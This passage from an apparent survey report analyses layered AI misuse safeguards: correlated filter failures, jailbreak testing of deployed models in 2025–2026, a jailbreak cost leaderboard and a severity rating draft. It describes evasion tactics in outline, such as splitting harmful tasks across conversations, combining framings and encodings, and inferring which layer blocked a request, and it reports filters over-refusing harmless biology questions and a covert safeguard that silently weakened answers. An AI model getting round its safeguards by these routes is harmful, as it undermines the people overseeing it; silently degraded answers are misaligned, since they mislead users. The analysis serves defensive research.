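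The published counts also show that a second program was still well worth having. The average program failed on about 702 tests in a million, while a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13, so the second program made failure about 54 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, a pair would have failed together on about 0.4 tests in a million, and the second program would have made failure about 1,900 times rarer.

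Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The method is attracting attention again because language models have made extra versions cheap to write, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions from a single language model might well share more faults than the versions the 27 students wrote for the experiment.

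Independence is harder to test in more reliable systems. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent in software that must almost never fail. Filters are similarly hard to test. If two filters each miss one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both should miss about one attack in a million, and checking that would take several million varied attacks. A much smaller test could still reveal a strong correlation, because with a correlation of 0.5, about one attack in 2,000 would get past both.

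### Combining weak defences

Knight and Leveson tested programs on random inputs and did not search for ones that would make several fail. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) studied attackers who search for such inputs. The targets were image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after a change too slight for a person to notice. The attacker knew everything about the classifier and its defences.

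In one experiment, researchers combined three detectors that other teams had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any detector flagged it. Without the detectors, the attacker had to change a picture by an average of 0.11 on a standard measure of distance. With all three, the average rose to 0.18, but the change was still imperceptible.

To find out why the combination added so little, He and colleagues made pictures that fooled one detector and tried them on the others. The table names each detector after its lead designer:

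| Pictures made to fool | Also fooled Gong's detector | Also fooled Metzen's | Also fooled Feinman's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector adds almost nothing as a second layer after either of the others, because it misses more than nine in ten of the pictures that fool them. An attacker who designed pictures to fool only Feinman's detector would do much worse, because each of the other two would catch about four-fifths of them. The benefit of a second layer depends on which layer the attack is designed to fool, and a sensible attacker would start with the one that is hardest to fool.

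Warren He and colleagues also broke two defences whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other. One used a group of specialised classifiers. To fool it, the attacker had to change pictures of handwritten digits 81% more than to fool a single classifier, but the changes were still small.

*ATHENA* (2020) argues for combining more defences, because two or three weak ones are rarely enough against every kind of attack, while the defences in a larger and more varied set can cover each other's gaps. Protecting a chatbot this way would be expensive if every defence were a separate language model.

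The attacker in the study by He and colleagues could inspect the defences and calculate which small changes to the input would help, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only the replies. The study's exact figures therefore don't apply to text filters. But an attack that works on one text filter may also work on another, for much the same reasons.

### Evidence from language models

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer of their prototype contributed, using a sample of prompts from the HackerOne programme:

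| Safeguards | Attack success rate | Share of remaining attacks that the added layer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 16% | – |
| Refusal training | about 14% | about 13% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | 86% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% | 75% |

Refusal training made little difference here, probably because testers had reworded many questions to look innocent.

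The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, so it wasn't redundant. Judging whether the two fail independently requires knowing how the output classifier performs alone. If it let through 3.5% of attacks by itself, a quarter of the original 14%, that would match the fraction in the table, and the misses would look independent. If it let through only 1% by itself, its misses would overlap heavily with the input classifier's. The 0.5% result with both classifiers is good evidence for using them together, but it is consistent with either case.

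*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers more direct evidence. The researchers scored attacks from human testers with a linear probe and two separate classifiers of different sizes, then compared how each ranked the attacks by suspiciousness. The two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's agreed with the larger classifier's. Adding the probe to the larger classifier also helped much more than adding the smaller classifier did.

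This suggests that a different kind of detector adds more than another detector of the same kind. But the comparison uses how the detectors rank all the attacks, while protection depends on the few attacks that score below both thresholds. Two detectors could rank the obvious attacks differently and still miss the same subtle ones.

### What layers have in common

Anthropic built both classifiers in its prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and trained them on data generated from the same constitution. If the constitution leaves out a kind of harm, or the model that writes the examples portrays it badly, both classifiers will have the same gap. The labels for the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* came from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe may have learned some of that classifier's errors.

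Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of Telugu written in Latin script. If an input filter can't interpret it, an output filter of the same type probably can't either. Multiplying the miss rates that a developer measured in English would then greatly overstate how well the filters protect chatbots used by Telugu speakers.

Filters that read the same text may fail on the same disguised wording. McKenzie and colleagues therefore gave their output filter only the response, so that prompt wording that got past the input filter could not affect the output filter. Anthropic's exchange classifier instead reads the response together with the prompt, to catch coded answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions that a developer could run both kinds.

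Nearly all these filters also check one exchange at a time. Someone planning to impersonate a bank could ask for a polite payment reminder in one conversation, help with a web form in another, and advice on matching a colour scheme in a third. Each request is harmless by itself, so a filter would be right to allow it. Adding more filters of this kind, or making them more accurate, wouldn't help.

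Some testers in the HackerOne programme tried to split harmful tasks in this way. Unlike a reconstruction attack, this leaves the user to put the pieces together, so no filter receives the whole task. The user could also take some of the pieces to another company's model.

Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that splitting a task takes some expertise. The weakness therefore matters more for people who already understand most of the task, although they also need less help. It is probably more serious in cybersecurity than in biology, because people can often build software from ordinary components and test it immediately.

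### Hiding which layer blocked the request

A service can make it harder for attackers to defeat its layers one at a time by giving the same reply whichever layer blocks a request. In the earlier example, if attackers could never tell which layer had blocked them, the average number of tries would rise from 2,000 to a million. McKenzie and colleagues observed in 2025 that users of Claude Opus 4's API could infer which stage had blocked a request.

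A service can't easily hide completely which safeguard blocked a request, because a block before the model starts writing looks different from one that cuts an answer off partway. The service could hold back the whole answer and delay every refusal by the same amount, but then no user could read an answer as the model writes it. Honest users would also find it harder to tell why the service had refused and whether rewording the question would help.

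Concealment doesn't protect against weaknesses that an attacker can find on another system. McKenzie and colleagues achieved their 33% success rate with attacks they had developed on a different system, without feedback from the target. Concealment is still worthwhile where it has few drawbacks, but it can't make up for filters that miss the same attacks.

### Making the layers different

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways in which several components could fail together and change the design to prevent them, rather than relying on separate teams happening to make different mistakes. Developers of safeguards can do something similar by varying the base model, the training data and the text that each filter receives. OpenAI, for example, separates refusal training from classifier training.

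Some differences between layers add more protection than others. A second filter with the same constitution and base model as the first may add little, whereas adding a probe to a classifier has measurable benefits. Darapaneni and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate a case where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model retrieves. An input filter that reads only the user's message lowers the attack's success rate from 80% to 76%. Adding an output filter lowers it to 42%, and giving untrusted documents to a separate model that has no permissions lowers it to about 4%.

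### Monitoring and banning accounts

Account reviews can address two weaknesses that extra filters leave in place. A reviewer, or a model that reads many conversations from one account, can notice that a series of individually harmless requests adds up to something dangerous. Bans also limit how many tries an attacker has to find a prompt that gets past the filters.

Suppose a company closes an account after ten blocked requests. An attacker who needs 2,000 tries would use up about 200 accounts, and one who needs a million would use up about 100,000. Getting 200 accounts may be feasible if signing up takes only an email address, but it is much harder if each account needs a verified identity or a payment card. Bans and well-separated layers therefore reinforce each other, since the layers increase the number of attempts a successful attack takes and bans make it harder to keep trying.

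An automatic ban would be unfair to some specialists, because false alarms are correlated too. Anthropic's early 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. A chemist who asked 40 questions like these would be blocked about ten times and lose the account, while most other users would never be blocked. Companies therefore need to review a user's questions before closing the account.

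Reviews also miss attackers who spread their requests over several accounts or companies, and a ban may come too late if a single answer is enough to do damage.

### When layers compound

The miss rates of separate layers come closest to multiplying when the attacker has little expertise, gets no useful feedback and can't make many attempts. If 100,000 such people each made ten attempts, two layers that each let through one attempt in 1,000 would together allow about one success. This estimate assumes that either layer can block a request alone, that both receive enough of the exchange to recognise the harm, and that their misses are close to independent.

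For a skilled team with many accounts and a way to test each layer, the effort needed to get past two layers is closer to the sum of the efforts needed for each than to their product. A second layer still makes the team do more work, but perhaps only twice as much. If the team can split the task into parts that are harmless by themselves, it may not have to defeat the filters at all.

A developer deciding whether to add a second filter should also compare that option with making the existing filter's threshold stricter. Two filters that each wrongly block 0.05% of harmless requests will together block up to 0.1%. If the first filter alone would miss 3% of attacks at a threshold that blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, and the two filters together miss 2.6%, then adding the second is a small improvement that requires running another model.

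Developers could measure whether filters miss the same attacks by running every filter on every test attack, including those another filter has already blocked. They could publish how often the second filter misses an attack that the first has missed. If that rate is close to the second filter's overall miss rate, multiplying the two filters' overall miss rates gives a reasonable estimate of how often both miss an attack of that kind. Developers would have to repeat the measurement after people had tried to beat both filters together, because filters whose misses had a low correlation on old attacks may still miss the same new ones.

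## Classifiers on deployed frontier models, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI added a monitor for biological and chemical threats to its publicly available o3 and o4-mini models. On 22 May, Anthropic added classifiers against weapons-related misuse to Claude Opus 4, which was also publicly available. A year later, both companies also filtered help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's filters had become strict enough to block basic biology questions.

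### Anthropic's first weapons filters

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protections as models become more capable. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections apply to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. It also wanted to gain experience with them before a model clearly needed them.

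Anthropic announced the filters as a defence against CBRN weapons in general, but according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they at first covered only biological weapons. The constitution had a third category between prohibited and clearly permissible uses, for requests that might be legitimate but could also help with a weapon. Anthropic wanted to stop people from getting long sequences of advice, not to block isolated facts such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

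Before the release, Anthropic tested how many prompts or answers the new filters blocked:

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Material from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks to make about 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons | 64.6% |

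Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in the last two tests, because the tests' designers had left out some of the most dangerous material. The filter was broad enough to block nearly three-quarters of a virology test that excludes some clearly hazardous information, so it would probably have blocked working virologists often.

Anthropic said that if its output classifiers went down and harmful answers got through, it would consider this somewhat worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was publicly available.

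### OpenAI's two-tier system

OpenAI's 2025 monitor was a model trained to reason about whether a prompt concerned dangerous materials. If a prompt did, the monitor directed the main model to withhold the advice, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. The technology site Nerdschalk reports that testers spent about 1,000 hours flagging unsafe conversations, and that the monitor had a block rate of 98.7%. Like Anthropic's 99.7%, this figure is weak evidence of how well the safeguard would stop a user who keeps rewording a blocked request.

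OpenAI later turned this into a cascade by putting a fast topic classifier in front of the reasoning monitor. For GPT-6 Astra, it uses several topic classifiers, some of which read the main model's activations. If any of them flags content, that content goes to the safety reasoner. This makes the first tier less likely to miss harmful content, but it gives the reasoner more harmless text to check.

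OpenAI tested the system for Astra on deliberately difficult material: borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples of misuse it had not yet seen. The reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5. This result can't be compared with the 98.7% from 2025 because the test material was different. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its other safety benchmarks, whose data and graders change between system cards.

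Astra's own refusals changed more than the monitor did. OpenAI measured them on biology prompts with the filters off:

| Kind of prompt | Desired behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use | Safe response | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless | No unnecessary refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The main model had become stricter with both harmful and harmless prompts, which probably explains part of SecureBio's similar result for the guarded system. But SecureBio used different questions, so subtracting one set of results from the other wouldn't show how much the filters contributed.

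The monitor also blocks some work that has legitimate uses. For example, users without special access can't get help with large-scale searches for software vulnerabilities or with a failed experiment on a respiratory virus. To avoid refusing such questions completely, OpenAI has trained its models since GPT-5 to give "safe completions". OpenAI explains that a general answer to a dual-use question may be safe where a detailed one would not be. The general answer is less useful to a researcher than a detailed one, but more useful than a refusal.

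OpenAI hired four private companies to look for jailbreaks in Astra's safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which stage had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that unlocked forbidden behaviour and preserved enough of the model's ability to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added mitigations for them. The search had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies, which no attacker should have. One part of the search alone took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, and few attackers would have comparable resources.

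### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use. According to Anthropic, that model is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. The safeguards were therefore the main difference between the public and partner versions. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the staff working on the safeguards, and it set a much wider safety margin than for any earlier model.

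The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). According to *Behold Mythos!*, a flagged request could get either a refusal or an answer from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, with a message notifying the user of the switch.

Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a fallback, AINews reported. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's classifiers had refused on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests, and each request had an independent 0.26% chance of a fallback, about 5% of sessions would include one. On that assumption, the Fable 5 filters intervened up to about five times as often per request as the Sonnet 4.5 classifiers.

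The average also hid large differences between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8, according to VKTR, while someone writing marketing copy might never have noticed the filters. The day after launch, a reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded. The same question got a normal answer by the time he published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* in Understanding AI. Even Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

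### A safeguard that users could not see

The biology and cybersecurity filters notified users when they intervened, but Fable 5's system card disclosed another safeguard that did not. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that this safeguard would weaken the answer when it detected a request related to cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said the restriction would avoid helping the companies most willing to break its terms of use.

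Hiding a safeguard deprives attackers of feedback, but it also misleads honest users. A researcher whose harmless question is visibly blocked can reword it or use another model. If the safeguard secretly weakens the answer instead, the researcher may mistake it for the model's best and build on it. Anyone measuring the model's ability at the affected tasks would also get misleading results.

The policy drew fierce criticism. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its own best model for the research it was hindering at other organisations.

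Anthropic changed the policy the day after launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to visible fallbacks to Opus 4.8 for these requests. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. The system card had disclosed the original policy, but users would not have known from it which of their answers the system had weakened.

### The export control order

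On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. This account comes from Anthropic and may not give the government's full reasoning, but the concern is understandable. The public model had the same underlying abilities as one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. Outsiders had bypassed its safeguards almost immediately, and nobody could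 yet be sure how much more the technique could get the model to do.

Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Fable 5. It said that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because it got past the filters only in the safety margin, where they block routine defensive work as a precaution.

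This comparison is good evidence of how much harm the reported examples could have done, but weaker evidence of what else the technique could do. If the Amazon researchers happened to choose easy vulnerabilities, weaker models would find them too, whether or not the same prompts could unlock something harder. A better test would be to try the technique on tasks that only a model like Mythos 5 can complete. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and found only routine defensive work, but it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion.

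Anthropic also reports some support from outside the company. It says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and considered both extraordinarily strong (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. This suggests that the fix satisfied the government, though it may still have disagreed with Anthropic about the original risk.

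### The retrained cybersecurity filter

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In a few of the other cases, the model might still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, so it does not measure how often the classifier would stop a new one.

The model had been unavailable to the public for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had previously found that it could train and test a new classifier in an afternoon, so most of that time probably went to reviewing the evidence and reaching agreement with the government. Anthropic has begun working with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity, partly to give governments an agreed basis for deciding when to act.

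The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although Anthropic did not say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive. If Anthropic is right that the bypass gave access only to things that weaker models could already do, the stricter filter prevented little direct harm. It may still have been a reasonable concession for restoring access to the model, and it somewhat strengthened the protection against more dangerous tasks.

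### The August biology update

By contrast, Anthropic made its biology filter less strict. The filter had blocked nearly all biology at launch because Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex tasks, and Anthropic's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They then retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

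Anthropic announced the result on 7 August. These are the main changes for users:

| Fable 5 now usually answers | Still goes to the fallback model |
|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms and laboratory results | Virology |
| Biology for students | Toxicology |
| More clinical questions from healthcare professionals | Molecular design |
| | Professional biology research and drug development |

By then, Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Claude Opus 5 as the fallback. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests, but false alarms may have fallen by a different amount. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch were harmless questions and the other 100 were requests that Anthropic still wanted to divert. An 85% drop would remove 850 fallbacks. If all 850 were harmless, false alarms would have fallen by 94%. If 800 were harmless and 50 were requests that Anthropic wanted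 to divert, false alarms would have fallen by 89%, and the filter would be missing half of the requests it was supposed to catch. Anthropic's check makes the second case unlikely, but the announcement does not include a miss rate.

Anthropic defends the broad filter at launch by arguing that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. This is fairly convincing, because a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 in June was no worse off than if Fable 5 had not come out, apart from any money spent on a subscription in the hope of using it. The argument gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts, and in August the company acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research.

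### Who measured the false refusals

Most of the published figures come from the companies that built the filters:

| Result | Who measured it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | Anthropic | Fable 5 at launch, including justified fallbacks |
| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic | Fable 5 after the August update, including justified fallbacks |
| 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests blocked | Anthropic | The safeguards released with Fable 5.1 |
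| 2.2% of harmless biology prompts refused | OpenAI | Astra without its filters |
| 4.7% of harmless requests refused | SecureBio | Astra with its safeguards |

Only SecureBio's figure comes from an outside organisation, though OpenAI provided the access and published the result. The independent evidence about Fable 5 is mostly anecdotal. A downgrade for "What is protein?" shows that the filter was extremely broad that day, but one question isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

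An outside test would also go out of date quickly, because Anthropic can change a classifier without changing the model's name, as it apparently did within a day or so for the protein question. To be useful, a test needs a named author, a published set of questions, a date, and an unfiltered or less filtered model for comparison. The companies could make such tests easier by publicly numbering each version of their filters.

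### Making a cautious filter less costly

With *fallback*, a user loses less from a false alarm than with a refusal. If a refusal takes away the whole value of an answer and a fallback takes away a fifth, diverting five harmless requests causes the same total loss as refusing one. The loss shrinks as the second model improves. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, so a user with an everyday question may hardly notice the switch.

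Fallback is least useful to the people the filter affects most. A drug developer, for example, may be paying for the ability that the fallback model lacks. Fallback is also safe only while the fallback model is too weak to give dangerous help in the filtered subject. Anthropic has to check this again each time it upgrades that model, which may eventually need a strict filter of its own.

Visible notices take very little effort to add, let users decide what to do next, and make errors easier to report. They also give attackers feedback, but the reaction to Fable 5's hidden safeguard suggests that users consider silent changes to their answers much worse than an honest refusal.

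Data retention could allow a looser real-time filter, because log reviews can catch some misuse afterwards. Anthropic said it would keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and promised not to train new models on the data. But retention is a problem for businesses with confidential material. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns customers that safety monitoring now comes close to potential government access. Opus 5 does not have the retention requirement, so these customers could choose it from the start, though they would give up Fable 5's extra abilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its later safeguards for businesses can protect data as well as zero retention does, while still letting it act against misuse.

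Better records of who sent a request can also protect other users. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its users, which lets OpenAI restrict one suspicious person without cutting off the whole app.

*Verified access* makes the largest measured difference. OpenAI lets vetted security professionals use a configuration called Daybreak Blue, which blocks less defensive work. In the company's tests, Astra completed these shares of the tasks:

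| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof of concept for a vulnerability | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised testing of a system's defences by simulated attack | 7.4% | 76.9% |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed all the tasks for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. But it fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests outside the programme's purpose, so vetted users still get a filtered model. OpenAI has a similar programme for life-science organisations. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

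These programmes work because a user's identity and purpose are often better evidence of intent than the text of a request. They also give attackers a reason to steal trusted customers' credentials, which would get them past the stricter filter without a jailbreak. Anthropic therefore pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, and OpenAI requires individuals to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

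Vetting takes time and favours people with an established employer. A student, an independent researcher or a small company may have a legitimate reason for a request but little proof of it, and will keep getting the cautious version. Wider identity checks might have helped in June, when Anthropic shut out every user because it couldn't tell which of them the order covered. But checking everyone's nationality would be a considerable intrusion for people who only want help with an essay or a spreadsheet.

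## Comparing developers' safeguards and rating jailbreaks, 2025 to 2026

Developers usually compare a new safeguard with their own previous one, so their figures rarely show which company's product is harder to misuse. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards between companies. Outside testers have measured safeguards by how much expert time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

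### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the first system, while attacking the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The UK government called this a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But the institute did not name the systems, and two systems are too few to establish a trend.

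Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. They measured how long an expert took to get the model to comply with most harmful requests, which doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, usually much faster outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences.

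These times can go out of date quickly. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the institute found attacks on systems from OpenAI and Anthropic and worked with the companies to fix them.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which compares four companies' models. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques included fictional framings, false claims of authority, encodings and scripted follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced tester.

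They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to a second set of 24, and those that again worked on at least half went on to all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

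| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5. The expert reused a small number of effective techniques, so the 448 jailbreaks do not represent 448 separate weaknesses.

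The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Language models graded the answers, and when people checked a sample of 600, the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would therefore score about 69% and fail to qualify. False positives were much rarer, at 2.3%.

### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are averages: the researchers divided what they had spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also modelled someone who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first success:

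cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

The modelled attacker tries each combination on eight requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. The formula also corrects for combinations that are near-copies of each other. By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in four of the domains, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $307 to $581. In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

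*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a lower figure for Grok in cybersecurity, $24, which appears to be an average of the first kind. It also describes a $58 attack as working in every domain. This conflicts with the full report, in which neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 is a statistical bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations succeed, the true success rate is probably below about three in 1,000, and the researchers converted this limit into a cost. The bound can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger. It is also rough. The researchers' formula implies that an attacker who tests every combination about 100 times should pay far more than one who discards most combinations after eight attempts, but they give $14,200 for both.

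FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap comes from comparing the bound with Grok's $58 average. When all the figures are based on the modelled attacker, the median cost across domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, so the bound is about 87 times Grok's cost and 36 times Gemini's. The ranking is more reliable than the size of the gap, because Timm and colleagues always got the same order when they varied their main assumptions. Grok was the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini and then the two models that withstood every attack.

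All these costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. They also exclude attacks that learn from the model's replies, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running these at scale would have cost too much. The test can therefore show that a system is easy to break, but not that it would withstand a skilled attacker.

### How much the classifiers contributed

FAR.AI tested whole systems through the companies' paid interfaces, so its results combine the effects of refusal training, classifiers and any other safeguards. The researchers also sent the requests without a jailbreak and recorded how many the service blocked before the model wrote anything, presumably with an input filter. These are the results for the more technical half of the requests:

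| Domain | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 100% | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 38.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 19.9% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Explosives | 100% | 5.6% | 0% | 0% |

Biology was the only domain in which all four services blocked most requests at this stage, and the only one in which random search broke none of the services. This suggests that the filters helped, though developers may also have trained their models harder to refuse biology requests. Safeguards other than early blocking can also work. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked few requests about chemistry or explosives before the model responded, but still had no universal jailbreaks in those domains.

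The leaderboard also leaves out false refusals. When FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. A company could do well on this test with a filter that many scientists would find unusable.

### Changes between releases

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as companies release new models. The first edition already includes some older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. The expert's combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other domains.

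Rankings can change within a few months. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, uses a different test, and in August it also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom of the models it had just added. A later table in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists Grok 4.7 High third. This is weak evidence about weapons or serious cyberattacks, which may need a different kind of test, but it is a reason not to judge a company by an old model.

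### A minimum standard

FAR.AI turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably gets usable help in the five domains. The standard requires only protection that other developers already provide. Timm and colleagues recommend combining filters on prompts and responses with monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations.

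FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services. That would be sensible, since a buyer can reject a service that fails without treating a pass as proof of safety. But a developer could pass by training its filters on the listed techniques, without making the filters much more robust to new ones, so FAR.AI would have to keep adding techniques for a pass to remain informative.

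### Rating a single jailbreak

When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 in response to US export controls, companies and officials had no common scale for judging how urgent a jailbreak report was. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cybersecurity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

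Reviewers give a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely people are to use it. The reviewers add the severity and likelihood scores to get a rating from low to critical, but the capability gain score limits how low or high that rating can be.

Suppose that a prompt on a public forum gets a guarded model to check websites for one old, well-known flaw that free scanners already detect. The second column of scores imagines that the same prompt instead gets the model to find obscure flaws of one type as well as it could without safeguards. The scores are illustrative:

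| Score | Old flaw | Obscure flaws | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | Free tools find the first, but only the unguarded model could match the second |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | The prompt works on many websites but for one type of task |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 | A novice can paste it in and let the model do the rest |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 | Anyone can look it up |
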